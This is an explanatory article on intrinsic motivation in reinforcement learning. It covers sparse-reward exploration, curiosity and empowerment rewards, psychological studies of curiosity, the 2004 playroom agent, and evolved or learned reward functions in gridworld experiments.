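# Intrinsically motivated subgoals and unsupervised skill discovery in reinforcement learning

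## Learning without a task reward: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal called the reward. An engineer usually defines the reward to measure success at one task, such as points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot has walked. An agent trained this way tends to learn that task and little else, and if success is rare it may learn nothing. Researchers have therefore also trained agents on rewards that the agents compute themselves. An agent might be rewarded for encountering something it failed to predict, reaching a state it had picked as a target, or behaving in ways an observer could tell apart. This approach is called intrinsic motivation, unsupervised reinforcement learning or, when the aim is a repertoire of behaviours, unsupervised skill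 discovery.

### A small gridworld

An agent starts in the top left cell of a grid with four rows and four columns. Each move takes it down one row and one column to the left or right, except that a left move from the leftmost column takes it straight down. The fourth move takes it off the bottom of the grid and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). The agent earns a reward of 1 if all four moves were to the right, and 0 otherwise.

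The state s is the cell the agent occupies, and the possible actions a are left and right. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, four moves to the right give a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, because the only reward arrives on the fourth move.

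A value function V(s) gives the average return from state s under a given policy. An agent that flips a coin at every move succeeds in one episode out of 16, so the starting cell has a value of about 0.046 under that policy; if the agent always goes right, the same cell has a value of 0.729. The action value Q(s,a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under the best policy, Q(start, right) is 0.729 and Q(start, left) is 0, since a single move left makes the reward unreachable for the rest of the episode. An agent with a correct table of Q values for the best policy can act well just by choosing the action with the larger value in each cell.

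Q-learning is a way to estimate that table from experience. All entries start at 0, and after each move from s to s′ the agent corrects one of them:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If α = 0.5, the first successful episode raises the entry for "right" in the bottom right cell from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. The next time the agent moves into that cell from the one before it on the diagonal, the earlier cell's entry for "right" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The reward's effect on the table spreads backwards in this way, one cell per visit. In large problems a neural network replaces the table, but the principle is the same.

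### Why random exploration fails

Until the first success, every correction in this scheme is zero. The values in the table stay at zero however many episodes the agent runs, so it has no grounds for preferring one action to another. The common method of usually taking the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one doesn't help, because all actions have the same value and the agent is always choosing at random.

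In a grid with N rows, an agent that chooses left or right at random in each row goes right every time with probability (1/2)^N. This is 1 in 16 for four rows, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty. If the agent chooses among four actions instead, its chance of producing an exact sequence of twenty is roughly one in a trillion. A reward that an agent acting at random almost never reaches is called a sparse reward, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known practical example.

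This grid is called deep sea. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) used it to show how common approaches to exploration fall short, and *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) included it in a standard set of experiments. In the version in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), a random draw for each cell determines which of the two actions moves right, so an agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

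In practice, learning fails at shallower depths than the count alone suggests. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic (a method that learns a policy and a value function together) could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes. At depth 15, an agent that picks each action by coin flip would reach the reward about three times in that many episodes, so a few chance successes are apparently not enough to learn from reliably.

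The task itself is easy, but exploring is hard. Suppose an agent deliberately heads for the far corner, going right wherever it already knows how and trying a random action elsewhere. It finds the best policy within N episodes, because each episode teaches it the correct move in at least one more cell of the diagonal. For N = 20, that is at most 20 episodes, compared with about a million if the agent always acts at random. This assumes that the agent knows which corner to aim for. The 2023 method, which favours actions whose value is still uncertain, needed a number of episodes that grew only with the square of the depth.

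A small nearby reward can make matters worse. *Space-sampled Value Decay* also describes RiverSwim, a row of six states with a current. Swimming with the current always succeeds and earns 5 each time at the near end. Swimming against it succeeds with a probability of 0.35 at most points, but the far end is worth 10,000. If an agent settles on the 5 and deviates at random, the current carries it back and it almost never reaches the far end.

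A designer could add rewards for intermediate steps, but must then know which steps lead to the goal. Such rewards can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward defines the task. It is computed outside the agent, which receives only the resulting numbers. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience or learning, not from success at the task. A simple example is a novelty bonus. The agent counts its visits to each cell and adds 1/√n to its own reward on the nth visit, so the bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula doesn't refer to the goal, but the bonus still changes how the agent searches. A grid with twenty rows has about a million sequences of moves but only 210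 cells that the agent can reach. Q-learning passes the bonus backwards like any other reward, so the agent comes to head for rarely visited cells several moves away.

The two rewards differ in where the signal is computed, but being computed inside the agent is not enough to make a reward intrinsic. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the example of hunger, which arises within the body but gives an animal an extrinsic motive to look for food. The paper treats an extrinsic reward as a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience. The reward in the grid is still worth 1 on the thousandth success, whereas the novelty bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) requires that the agent compute the reward only from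 what it observes in its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. The computation can use the agent's learned model of the world and its internal representations, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) points out. These definitions leave some cases unclear, such as an agent that rewards itself for reaching subgoals from a list that a programmer wrote.

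Many systems train on a weighted sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. The policy that maximises this sum may not be the best policy for the task. Other systems first train for a long period without extrinsic reward, which is called reward-free pretraining, and then continue training on a task's reward, which is called fine-tuning.

### Skills, options and goals

An ordinary policy represents one way of behaving, but a single network can represent many if the policy takes an extra input. A skill is a policy conditioned on a code z that stays fixed while the skill runs. A simulated walker might hop forwards when z = 1 and roll onto its back when z = 2. Training determines which behaviour each code produces. A goal-conditioned policy instead takes a description of a result, such as "be in the third cell of the bottom row", and its reward depends on whether the agent achieves it. A subgoal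 is a state or condition that the agent is rewarded for reaching on the way to something else.

An option is a policy with rules for which states it can start in and when it stops. The agent can choose an option as if it were one long action. If the agent in the twenty-row grid chooses between "four moves right" and "four moves left", it makes five choices per episode instead of twenty, and random choice succeeds on average once in 32 episodes. This gain depends on having suitable options. If both options alternate between right and left, the agent will never reach the reward.

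### Entropy and mutual information

Much of the later work measures behaviour in bits. The entropy of a random quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and it is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. If an agent in a house with four rooms spends a quarter of its time in each, the entropy of its location is 2 bits. If it spends 97 per cent of its time in one room and 1 per cent in each of the others, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The entropy of the states an agent visits is called the state entropy.

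Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let Z be the skill that is running, drawn with equal chances from four, and let S be the room in which the agent ends up. The mutual information has two equivalent forms:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the skill that remains once the room is known, and H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about the room that remains once the skill is known. Three cases, with all values in bits:

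| Where the four skills end | H(Z) | H(Z given S) | H(S) | H(S given Z) | I(S;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each in a room of its own | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two in the kitchen, two in the hall | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every skill in any room, at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last case, the agent covers the house as evenly as in the first, but choosing a skill gives no control over where the agent goes.

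As exact quantities the two forms never disagree. A learning agent has only estimates, though, and there the choice of form has consequences. With H(Z) − H(Z|S), the designer fixes the distribution of skills, so H(Z) is a constant, and the remaining work is to train a discriminator, a network that guesses which skill is running from the states visited. With H(S) − H(S|Z), the agent has to estimate how widely its states are spread, which is harder when a state is a camera image, but the pressure to cover ground then stands openly in the formula. The reward formulas in Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, a benchmark for reward-free pretraining, show both in use: the skill-discovery method DIAYN relies on the first form and a method named APS on the second. (The prose of that paper has the two the wrong way round.)

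### Three families of intrinsic reward

Laskin and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Knowledge-based methods reward the agent for experience that its model predicts poorly or with high uncertainty, or that improves the model. Data-based methods reward it for raising the entropy of the states it visits. Competence-based methods reward it for control over outcomes, often measured as the mutual information between skills and states or, in empowerment, between actions and the states that follow.

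The borders between these categories are not firm. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, has only two types, knowledge-based and competence-based, and counts novelty bonuses as knowledge-based. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most classifications include those two broad categories. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, keep three and call them curiosity, entropy and competency. However, they place SMM in the entropy family, while Laskin and colleagues had counted it as competence-based. Both placements are defensible because SMM has variants with and without skills.

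### Reuse and instrumental subgoals

The usefulness of learning without a task reward depends partly on whether the behaviours an agent learns from intrinsic reward can be reused when a task arrives. Laskin and colleagues test this by pretraining an agent without task reward for up to two million steps, fine-tuning it on a task for 100,000 steps and then measuring its performance. Their procedure mainly carries over the policy.

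Keller and colleagues studied whether the agent's learned model of its world could be reused. They ran 24 intrinsic rewards in a common framework, then trained separate task policies inside the resulting models, with no task-directed practice in the environment. On 25 simulated control tasks with body measurements as input, many of the methods matched an agent trained on the task reward. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent sees as images, the best method reached 51 per cent of the task-reward agent's performance, and many of the entropy and competency methods did no better than random exploration. Good results on simple body control are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on tasks in which one achievement builds on another.

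The other question is whether and why an agent without a task would learn instrumental subgoals, which are worth reaching because they help with many final goals. Getting a key that opens several doors is one example. For a walking robot, standing up is another, since both walking and running depend on it. An agent without a task has no final goal for such a subgoal to serve. It may still learn to stand, because it can reach more new states upright than lying on the floor, or it may never stand and instead learn many ways of twitching on its back. If agents do learn instrumental subgoals this way, it is still unclear whether they found them as a means to more intrinsic reward or whether the designer's reward formula already measured something generally useful, such as the number of future states the agent can reach.

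## Curiosity and competence in psychology, and the playroom agent of 2004

In the 1940s and early 1950s the American psychologist Clark Hull traced all motivation to bodily needs. A lack of food or water creates a drive, which energises behaviour, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. Other things become rewarding by association, as a sound does if it regularly comes before food. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement. On Hull's theory, known as drive reduction, an animal with enough food and water and no pain to avoid has little reason to do anything.

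### What drive reduction could not explain

*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes animal behaviour that hunger and thirst did not explain. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space rather than eat, rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical latch. The monkeys worked at it for many hours and learned to open it without error, although they got no food or water as a reward. Harlow introduced the term "intrinsic motivation" that year, and his group proposed that monkeys have a manipulation drive.

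A follower of Hull could reply that exploring had led to food in the past and so had become a secondary reward. Most psychologists came to reject this for two reasons. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. And a secondary reward loses its power if the primary reward stops following it, but the chance to explore does not. Both sides agreed that exploration helps animals survive, but they disagreed over whether each animal learns the value of exploring during its life or evolution builds it in.

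Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity make a thing worth exploring. He thought animals prefer these in moderate amounts, because too much novelty becomes unpleasant. Drive reduction can explain why an animal gets rid of a disturbance, but not why these animals sought one out.

A 1957 experiment by William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise suggests why the preferred amount of complexity changes over time. They put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. Horizontal stripes look nearly constant to a running rat, while vertical ones flicker past. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but rats that first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. Dember and Earl proposed that a stimulus becomes simpler to an animal as the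 animal gets used to it, so the animal moves on to something slightly more complex.

In 1959, Robert White objected to the growing list of drives. Unlike eating a meal, manipulating a latch corrects no bodily deficit and has no natural end. An increase in a drive to explore or manipulate can even be rewarding, whereas Hull's theory requires rewards to reduce drives. White proposed a single motive behind exploration, manipulation and play, which he called effectance, "an intrinsic need to deal with the environment." Effectance explains why animals stay active when they have no urgent bodily needs. It produces competence, the ability to interact effectively with the environment, and the animal can later use what it learned in play for many purposes.

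Edward Deci and Richard Ryan extended the idea to adults, who paint pictures and climb mountains for no obvious external reward. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, quote Ryan and Deci's definition of intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence." By this definition, a student who does mathematics homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated, but one who does it to get a job later is not, even if nobody else is applying pressure. To write a reward, a programmer needs to know which measurable property of an activity makes it satisfying, and the definition doesn't specify one.

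### From theories to formulas

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out that curiosity doesn't need its own learning algorithm, because an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm will work with a different reward. His agent learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and earns reward when the model's predictions improve.

Rewarding improvement is different from rewarding error. Latyshev and Panov write the two signals as

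error: r = |s′ − M(s)|

improvement: r = |M(t) − M(t−n)|

where M(s) is the model's prediction from state s, s′ is the state that actually follows, and M(t) is the model at time t. The second formula measures how much the model has changed over the last n steps. One common way to compute it is to compare the model's average error then and now. With invented numbers for three activities:

| Activity | Error before | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for improvement |
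|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar toy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A new toy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Guessing coin flips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep guessing coin flips, but one rewarded for improving its predictions will play with the new toy until it has nothing more to learn from it. Rewarding the rate of improvement, called learning progress, produces much the same preference for intermediate difficulty that Berlyne described. The preferred activity shifts as the agent learns, as it did for the rats in the runway, and the designer doesn't have to specify the right amount of novelty in advance.

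Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan divided intrinsic motives into knowledge-based and competence-based ones, roughly motives to predict and motives to control. An agent could learn to predict a pendulum's swing perfectly without being able to stop it. A motive based on learning progress can be of either kind, depending on whether the agent tracks its prediction errors or its success at goals. Barto, following White, favors competence. He thinks an agent should learn skills that let it control its environment, and that it needs only limited models of the parts of the world relevant to those skills. He contrasts this with Schmidhuber's position that the sole purpose of intrinsic motivation is to learn an accurate predictive model.

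Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner implemented a learning-progress algorithm in a robot in 2007. Such algorithms monitor how performance on each activity changes with practice and reward the agent for the activities where it is changing. Salge and colleagues report that the mechanism could push the robot towards situations in which it learned fastest. What an agent learns fastest isn't necessarily useful, though, and the playroom agent was an attempt to learn reusable skills.

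### The playroom agent

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) built a simulated room containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks and a toy monkey. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker that it can place on things. It can move the eye one step in any of four directions, or send it to the hand, the marker or a random object. It can also bring the hand or the marker to the eye. When the eye and hand are on the same object, the agent can perform that object's action, such as flicking the switch or kicking the ball.

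The objects depend on one another. Pressing the blue block turns music on and pressing the red one turns it off, but both look grey in the dark. A kicked ball travels to the marker, and the bell rings if the ball hits it. The monkey makes frightened sounds only if the bell rings while the room is dark and music is playing. To frighten the monkey, the agent must turn on the light, find and press the blue block, turn the light off, put the marker on the bell and kick the ball. Counting eye, hand and marker movements, this takes 14 steps.

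The designers declared changes in light or sound intensity to be salient events. The first time one occurs, the agent creates an option for bringing it about, which stops when the event happens. The set of states in which the option can start grows backwards from there, as the agent finds states that lead into the set. The agent also learns an option model, which predicts where the option will end if it starts in a given state. When a move from s to s′ produces a salient event, the intrinsic reward is

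r = c [1 − P(s′|s)]

where c is a constant and P(s′|s) is the probability that the event's option model gave to this outcome. All other moves earn no intrinsic reward. With c = 1, an event to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 earns 0.9, and one to which it gave 0.9 earns 0.1. The designers modelled this on dopamine neurons, which respond to a striking new stimulus and respond less as it becomes familiar.

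The intrinsic reward affects only the values that the agent uses to decide what to do next. Each option has its own table of values, which measures how well each action leads to that option's event. The agent updates all the options at once from the same experience, including options that aren't running. It can also choose one option as a step within another.

At first the agent acts at random. Once it has met an unpredicted event a few times, the reward draws it back to that event, and the repetition improves both the option and its model. The reward then shrinks and the agent moves on. The agent first learned to turn the light on and off. It learned the events that depend on others later, and the monkey's cry was the hardest. Chentanez and colleagues found that the agent learned the complex skills fairly quickly once it had the simpler ones. They inspected the learned policies and confirmed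 that the complex options were built out of simpler ones.

The agent also kept flicking the light switch after this had stopped earning much reward, because it needed the light on to start the music and off to frighten the monkey. Flicking the switch had become an instrumental subgoal, but the events it helped the agent reach had value only because the designers had put them on the list.

To test the effect on a task, the researchers added an extrinsic reward for making the monkey cry out. They compared an agent that received only this reward with one that also received the intrinsic reward, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The second agent learned the task much more easily. This is limited evidence of reuse, because both agents could earn the extrinsic reward from the start, so neither learned its skills before the task existed. The monkey's cry was also one of the salient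 events, so the second agent received intrinsic reward for the exact outcome that the task required. The experiment also had no third agent with options but no intrinsic reward, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

The designers made much more than the reward formula by hand. They chose which events counted as salient, and they gave the agent sensors that identified objects by name instead of showing it an image. They supplied convenient actions, such as moving the eye straight to an object, and built a room in which easy events were steps towards hard ones. They intended light and sound changes to be salient in many environments. They also acknowledged that the domain was a toy, and that surprise at salient events can't account for much of what makes exploration interesting.

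### Do people follow these rewards?

The learning-progress hypothesis has since returned to psychology from robotics, as *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* notes, and researchers can now test it on people. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online game. On each turn, a player saw a monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. The second family added an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose the family themselves. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much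 as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no goal.

The players with a test ahead spent 37 per cent of their turns on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. Those without a goal spent 33 per cent on the easiest. To explain individual choices, the researchers gave each family a utility:

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

PC is the player's success over the last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15 turns. The weights w₁ and w₂ are fitted separately for each player. The model with both terms beat models with only one for 71 per cent of players in the test group and 74 per cent in the other group, after a penalty for its extra parameter.

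That is good evidence that people are sensitive to their progress, but poor evidence that they generally seek it. The normalised weight on LP averaged only 0.06 in the test group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both, so many players must have had negative weights. Of the players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly chose families where they were doing badly. Players were not assigned to these strategies, so the difference could partly reflect who was good at the game.

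Other experiments support this. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that people stayed longer in an environment while they were making progress there, and that both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found similar preferences in 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game, reported in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*. Researchers still disagree about how to measure learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that a measure should use the absolute size of the change, and that new experiments are needed to distinguish between the competing versions.

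A different motive is empowerment, which roughly means how much an agent's actions can influence its future. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues looked for this motive in 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The researchers measured an element's empowerment by how many other elements it can help to make, which is 83 for "human" and one for "alien".

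Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment, a tendency almost absent from simulated random play. They were also more likely to keep playing after making such elements. A mixture of empowerment and uncertainty (a preference for elements they had rarely used) described their choices best. The empowerment effect disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable meanings. People evidently used their knowledge of the world to guess which elements would be useful, and an agent that learns from scratch has no such knowledge. However, a player who wanted a large collection and thought a few moves ahead would also prefer "human" to "alien", so players may have sought empowerment as a way to collect more elements.

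In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024) found that children at play relied more on uncertainty and less on empowerment than adults did, and that the gap narrowed with age.

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared people with artificial agents. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools, for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective. Adults who reached more of the game's milestones also scored higher on state entropy, information gain (how many new things they tried) and empowerment. Children who reached more milestones scored higher on entropy and empowerment, but not on information gain. The adults explored further than agents that had trained for a million steps on rewards for entropy or information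 gain.

These correlations don't show what the players wanted. The researchers estimated empowerment from each player's own record and added it up over all states, counting untried actions as giving almost no control. A player who tried more things in more situations would therefore tend to score higher, whatever the motive. The researchers didn't train an agent on empowerment because calculating that reward at scale required too much computation. In a smaller analysis of ten children, those who more often stated goals aloud reached more milestones (a correlation of 0.80), but the direction of cause is unclear.

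Learning progress has the best support in people of the computational motives, because it helps predict their moment-to-moment choices in several experiments and at different ages. The support is moderate, since novelty and current success also matter and individuals vary widely. The evidence for empowerment comes from far more players, but mostly from one game in which prior knowledge was essential. None of these studies compared the two motives in the same task, so we can't tell from them which is stronger.

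## Evolved reward functions and the optimal reward problem

If evolution built a liking for exploration into animals, it presumably did so because animals that explored left more offspring. Natural selection acts on fitness, meaning reproductive success, but an animal learns during its life from rewards such as the taste of food. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) therefore searches for the reward function that gives a learning animal the highest fitness. In its simulations, many other rewards led to higher fitness than a reward for fitness alone.

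### Search outside, learning inside

The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max E[F(h)], for r in R

Here R is a set of candidate reward functions, and h is the full history of one lifetime. In each lifetime, a particular kind of learning agent starts from scratch in a randomly drawn environment and learns from the reward r. The fitness function F turns the history into one score, such as the number of meals eaten, and E[F(h)] is the average score over environments and chance events. A reward function is therefore optimal only for a given learner, set of candidates and range of environments. R always includes a function that directly rewards fitness, so r* can't have a lower average score than that function.

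Finding r* takes two nested loops. The outer loop picks a candidate reward. The inner loop samples an environment, creates an agent whose Q values are all close to zero, lets it learn from the candidate reward for a whole lifetime, and records its fitness. After many lifetimes, the program averages the fitness scores and the outer loop moves on to the next candidate. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a grid of possible values instead of simulating mutation or breeding.

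Only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next, because each agent's Q values disappear when its lifetime ends. The reward can therefore capture what is true in every environment, such as the value of food, while each agent has to learn where the food is.

### Why reward drinking?

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, the agent lives for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change only between lifetimes. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating removes hunger for one step, and fitness is the number of steps without hunger. Drinking doesn't directly increase fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

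Each candidate reward gives a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 candidates, and this one was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the 0.04 difference in the top row is what matters, and it acts as a penalty for thirst. Every candidate that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst, and performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04.

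The penalty helps because the agent's first drink improves its reward immediately. An agent rewarded only for eating gets no immediate sign that drinking was useful. It has to drink, reach the food before it is thirsty again and eat, and then Q-learning has to pass the value of the meal back to the water one cell at a time. Each new agent must repeat this process.

The penalty must also be small. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so with a penalty of 0.04 per step it is worth about 0.4, slightly less than a meal. With a penalty of 0.4 it would be worth about 4, and the agent would have reason to stay near the water. Some candidate rewards kept agents free of thirst much longer than the best reward did, but those agents ate too little.

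The negative rewards for hunger also make the agent explore. Q values start near zero, so actions that the agent has tried while hungry soon look worse than untried ones. Candidate reward functions that gave a positive reward for eating and zero otherwise did very poorly, presumably because they lacked this effect.

Drinking is an instrumental subgoal here because its only use is to make eating possible. But it is useful in every environment, so the search made it rewarding in itself.

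### Play before there is food

The second experiment used the same grid with two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food is gone. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals. The 54,000 candidate rewards could depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes.

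Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) list the best reward values in a longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*. With food available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open, and between −0.05 and −0.01 in other hungry states. It rewarded opening boxes as well as eating.

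In another version, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. No agent could gain fitness in that time, but agents with the best reward still learned to find and open the boxes. When food appeared, they began eating at close to their final rate. Agents with a purely fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes contain food. These agents also tended to wait beside one box, while those with the best reward ran between the two and so ate more often.

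Unlike the playroom agent, these agents learned a skill before there was a task to use it on. This is a special kind of reuse, though, because the search had selected their reward function by testing candidates on lifetimes in which food eventually appeared.

The 2010 paper concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating contributes to reproductive success more directly than play does, but both are only means to it. On this view, the less directly a reward is connected to reproductive success, the more intrinsic it is.

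### Why a perfect agent would not need this

A reward for fitness already favours drinking and opening boxes, since both lead to food. An agent with enough time and a good enough learning method would discover this. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a different reward helps because real agents are limited by short lives, planning only a few steps ahead or a faulty model of the world. In their version, a designer replaces evolution and the designer's goal replaces fitness.

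They tested this in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The agent learns a model of the grid and uses it to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Its reward is

r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. A positive β₂ rewards the agent for doing what it hasn't done recently. The researchers searched for the best weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9.

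At a planning depth of 0, the agent acts at random, so no reward helps. At depths of 8 or more, it can always see a path to the worm, and the designer's reward, which is given only for worms, is already optimal. At depths in between, the extra term helped greatly. At some depths, an agent with the best reward did as well as an agent that used the designer's reward and planned two steps further.

The effect was much larger when the agent could see the worm only from the same cell. Its model then wrongly predicted food at places where it had found food before, and no amount of planning corrected the mistake. The results over 200,000 steps were:

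| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward only | 0.009 |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on the recency term and only 0.147 on eating. It made up for much of the agent's faulty reasoning, but an agent that reasoned better still ate about 50% more worms.

Agents with other limitations need other rewards. In a third environment, the agent's sensors couldn't distinguish two cells inside a dark room, so its model of the room was always wrong. The best reward strongly penalised going where the model made systematic errors. The agent trained with this reward learned to bypass the room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 14 under the designer's reward. Rewarding prediction error would probably have drawn the agent into the room.

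Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward. But this follows almost directly from their definition, because their unbounded agent can carry out any rule that links past experience to action, including the best one. Such an agent would still drink and explore, but only as far as doing so served its goal. The 2010 paper quotes a stronger claim by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, that an agent that fully understands the world does strictly better if it cares only about its number of descendants than if it also values eating or sex.

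Optimal rewards can produce a lasting change in an agent's behaviour, unlike shaping rewards, which are bonuses constructed to leave the best policy unchanged. Shaping can speed up learning, but its influence fades as the agent learns, so it can't help an agent that gets stuck because its model is faulty.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Testing every candidate works only for very simple rewards. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) presents a method that improves the agent's reward function during a single lifetime. A planner chooses actions based on this function, so a small change to a reward weight slightly changes the probability of each action. The method estimates from experience how such changes affect the designer's reward, and adjusts the weights to increase that reward. Under certain assumptions the weights converge, typically to a local optimum.

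Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to learning across many lifetimes. Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier inputs, and it reads everything that has happened to the agent so far in its life. Each agent starts with a random policy and learns only from this network's output. The network itself trains to maximise the extrinsic reward collected over the whole lifetime, using the gradient

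∇J(η) = E[ G × ∇ log π(a|s) × ∇θ ]

G is the extrinsic reward from this point to the end of the lifetime. The middle term is how the policy's weights θ affect the probability of the action taken, and the last term is how the reward network's weights η affected θ through the agent's learning. Together, the three terms estimate how a slightly different reward would have changed the agent's success. An earlier method, LIRPG, used a similar gradient but included only the return from single episodes, so its gradient did not favor rewards that encourage an agent to sacrifice one episode to learn something useful for the next.

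The researchers trained a separate reward network for each of four gridworlds:

| World | Set-up | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | A hidden goal stays in one place for 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | In each lifetime A is worth −1 to 1, B −0.5 to 0 and C 0 to 0.5 | Trying A and C, avoiding B, then choosing the better one |
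| Key-Box | The same objects are in boxes, and the agent needs a key worth nothing in itself | Getting the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Becoming less committed to the current best object shortly before a swap |

A fixed novelty bonus also encouraged exploration in Empty Rooms, but it kept distracting the agent after the agent found the goal. In Key-Box, agents trained on extrinsic reward alone never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward behaved almost optimally.

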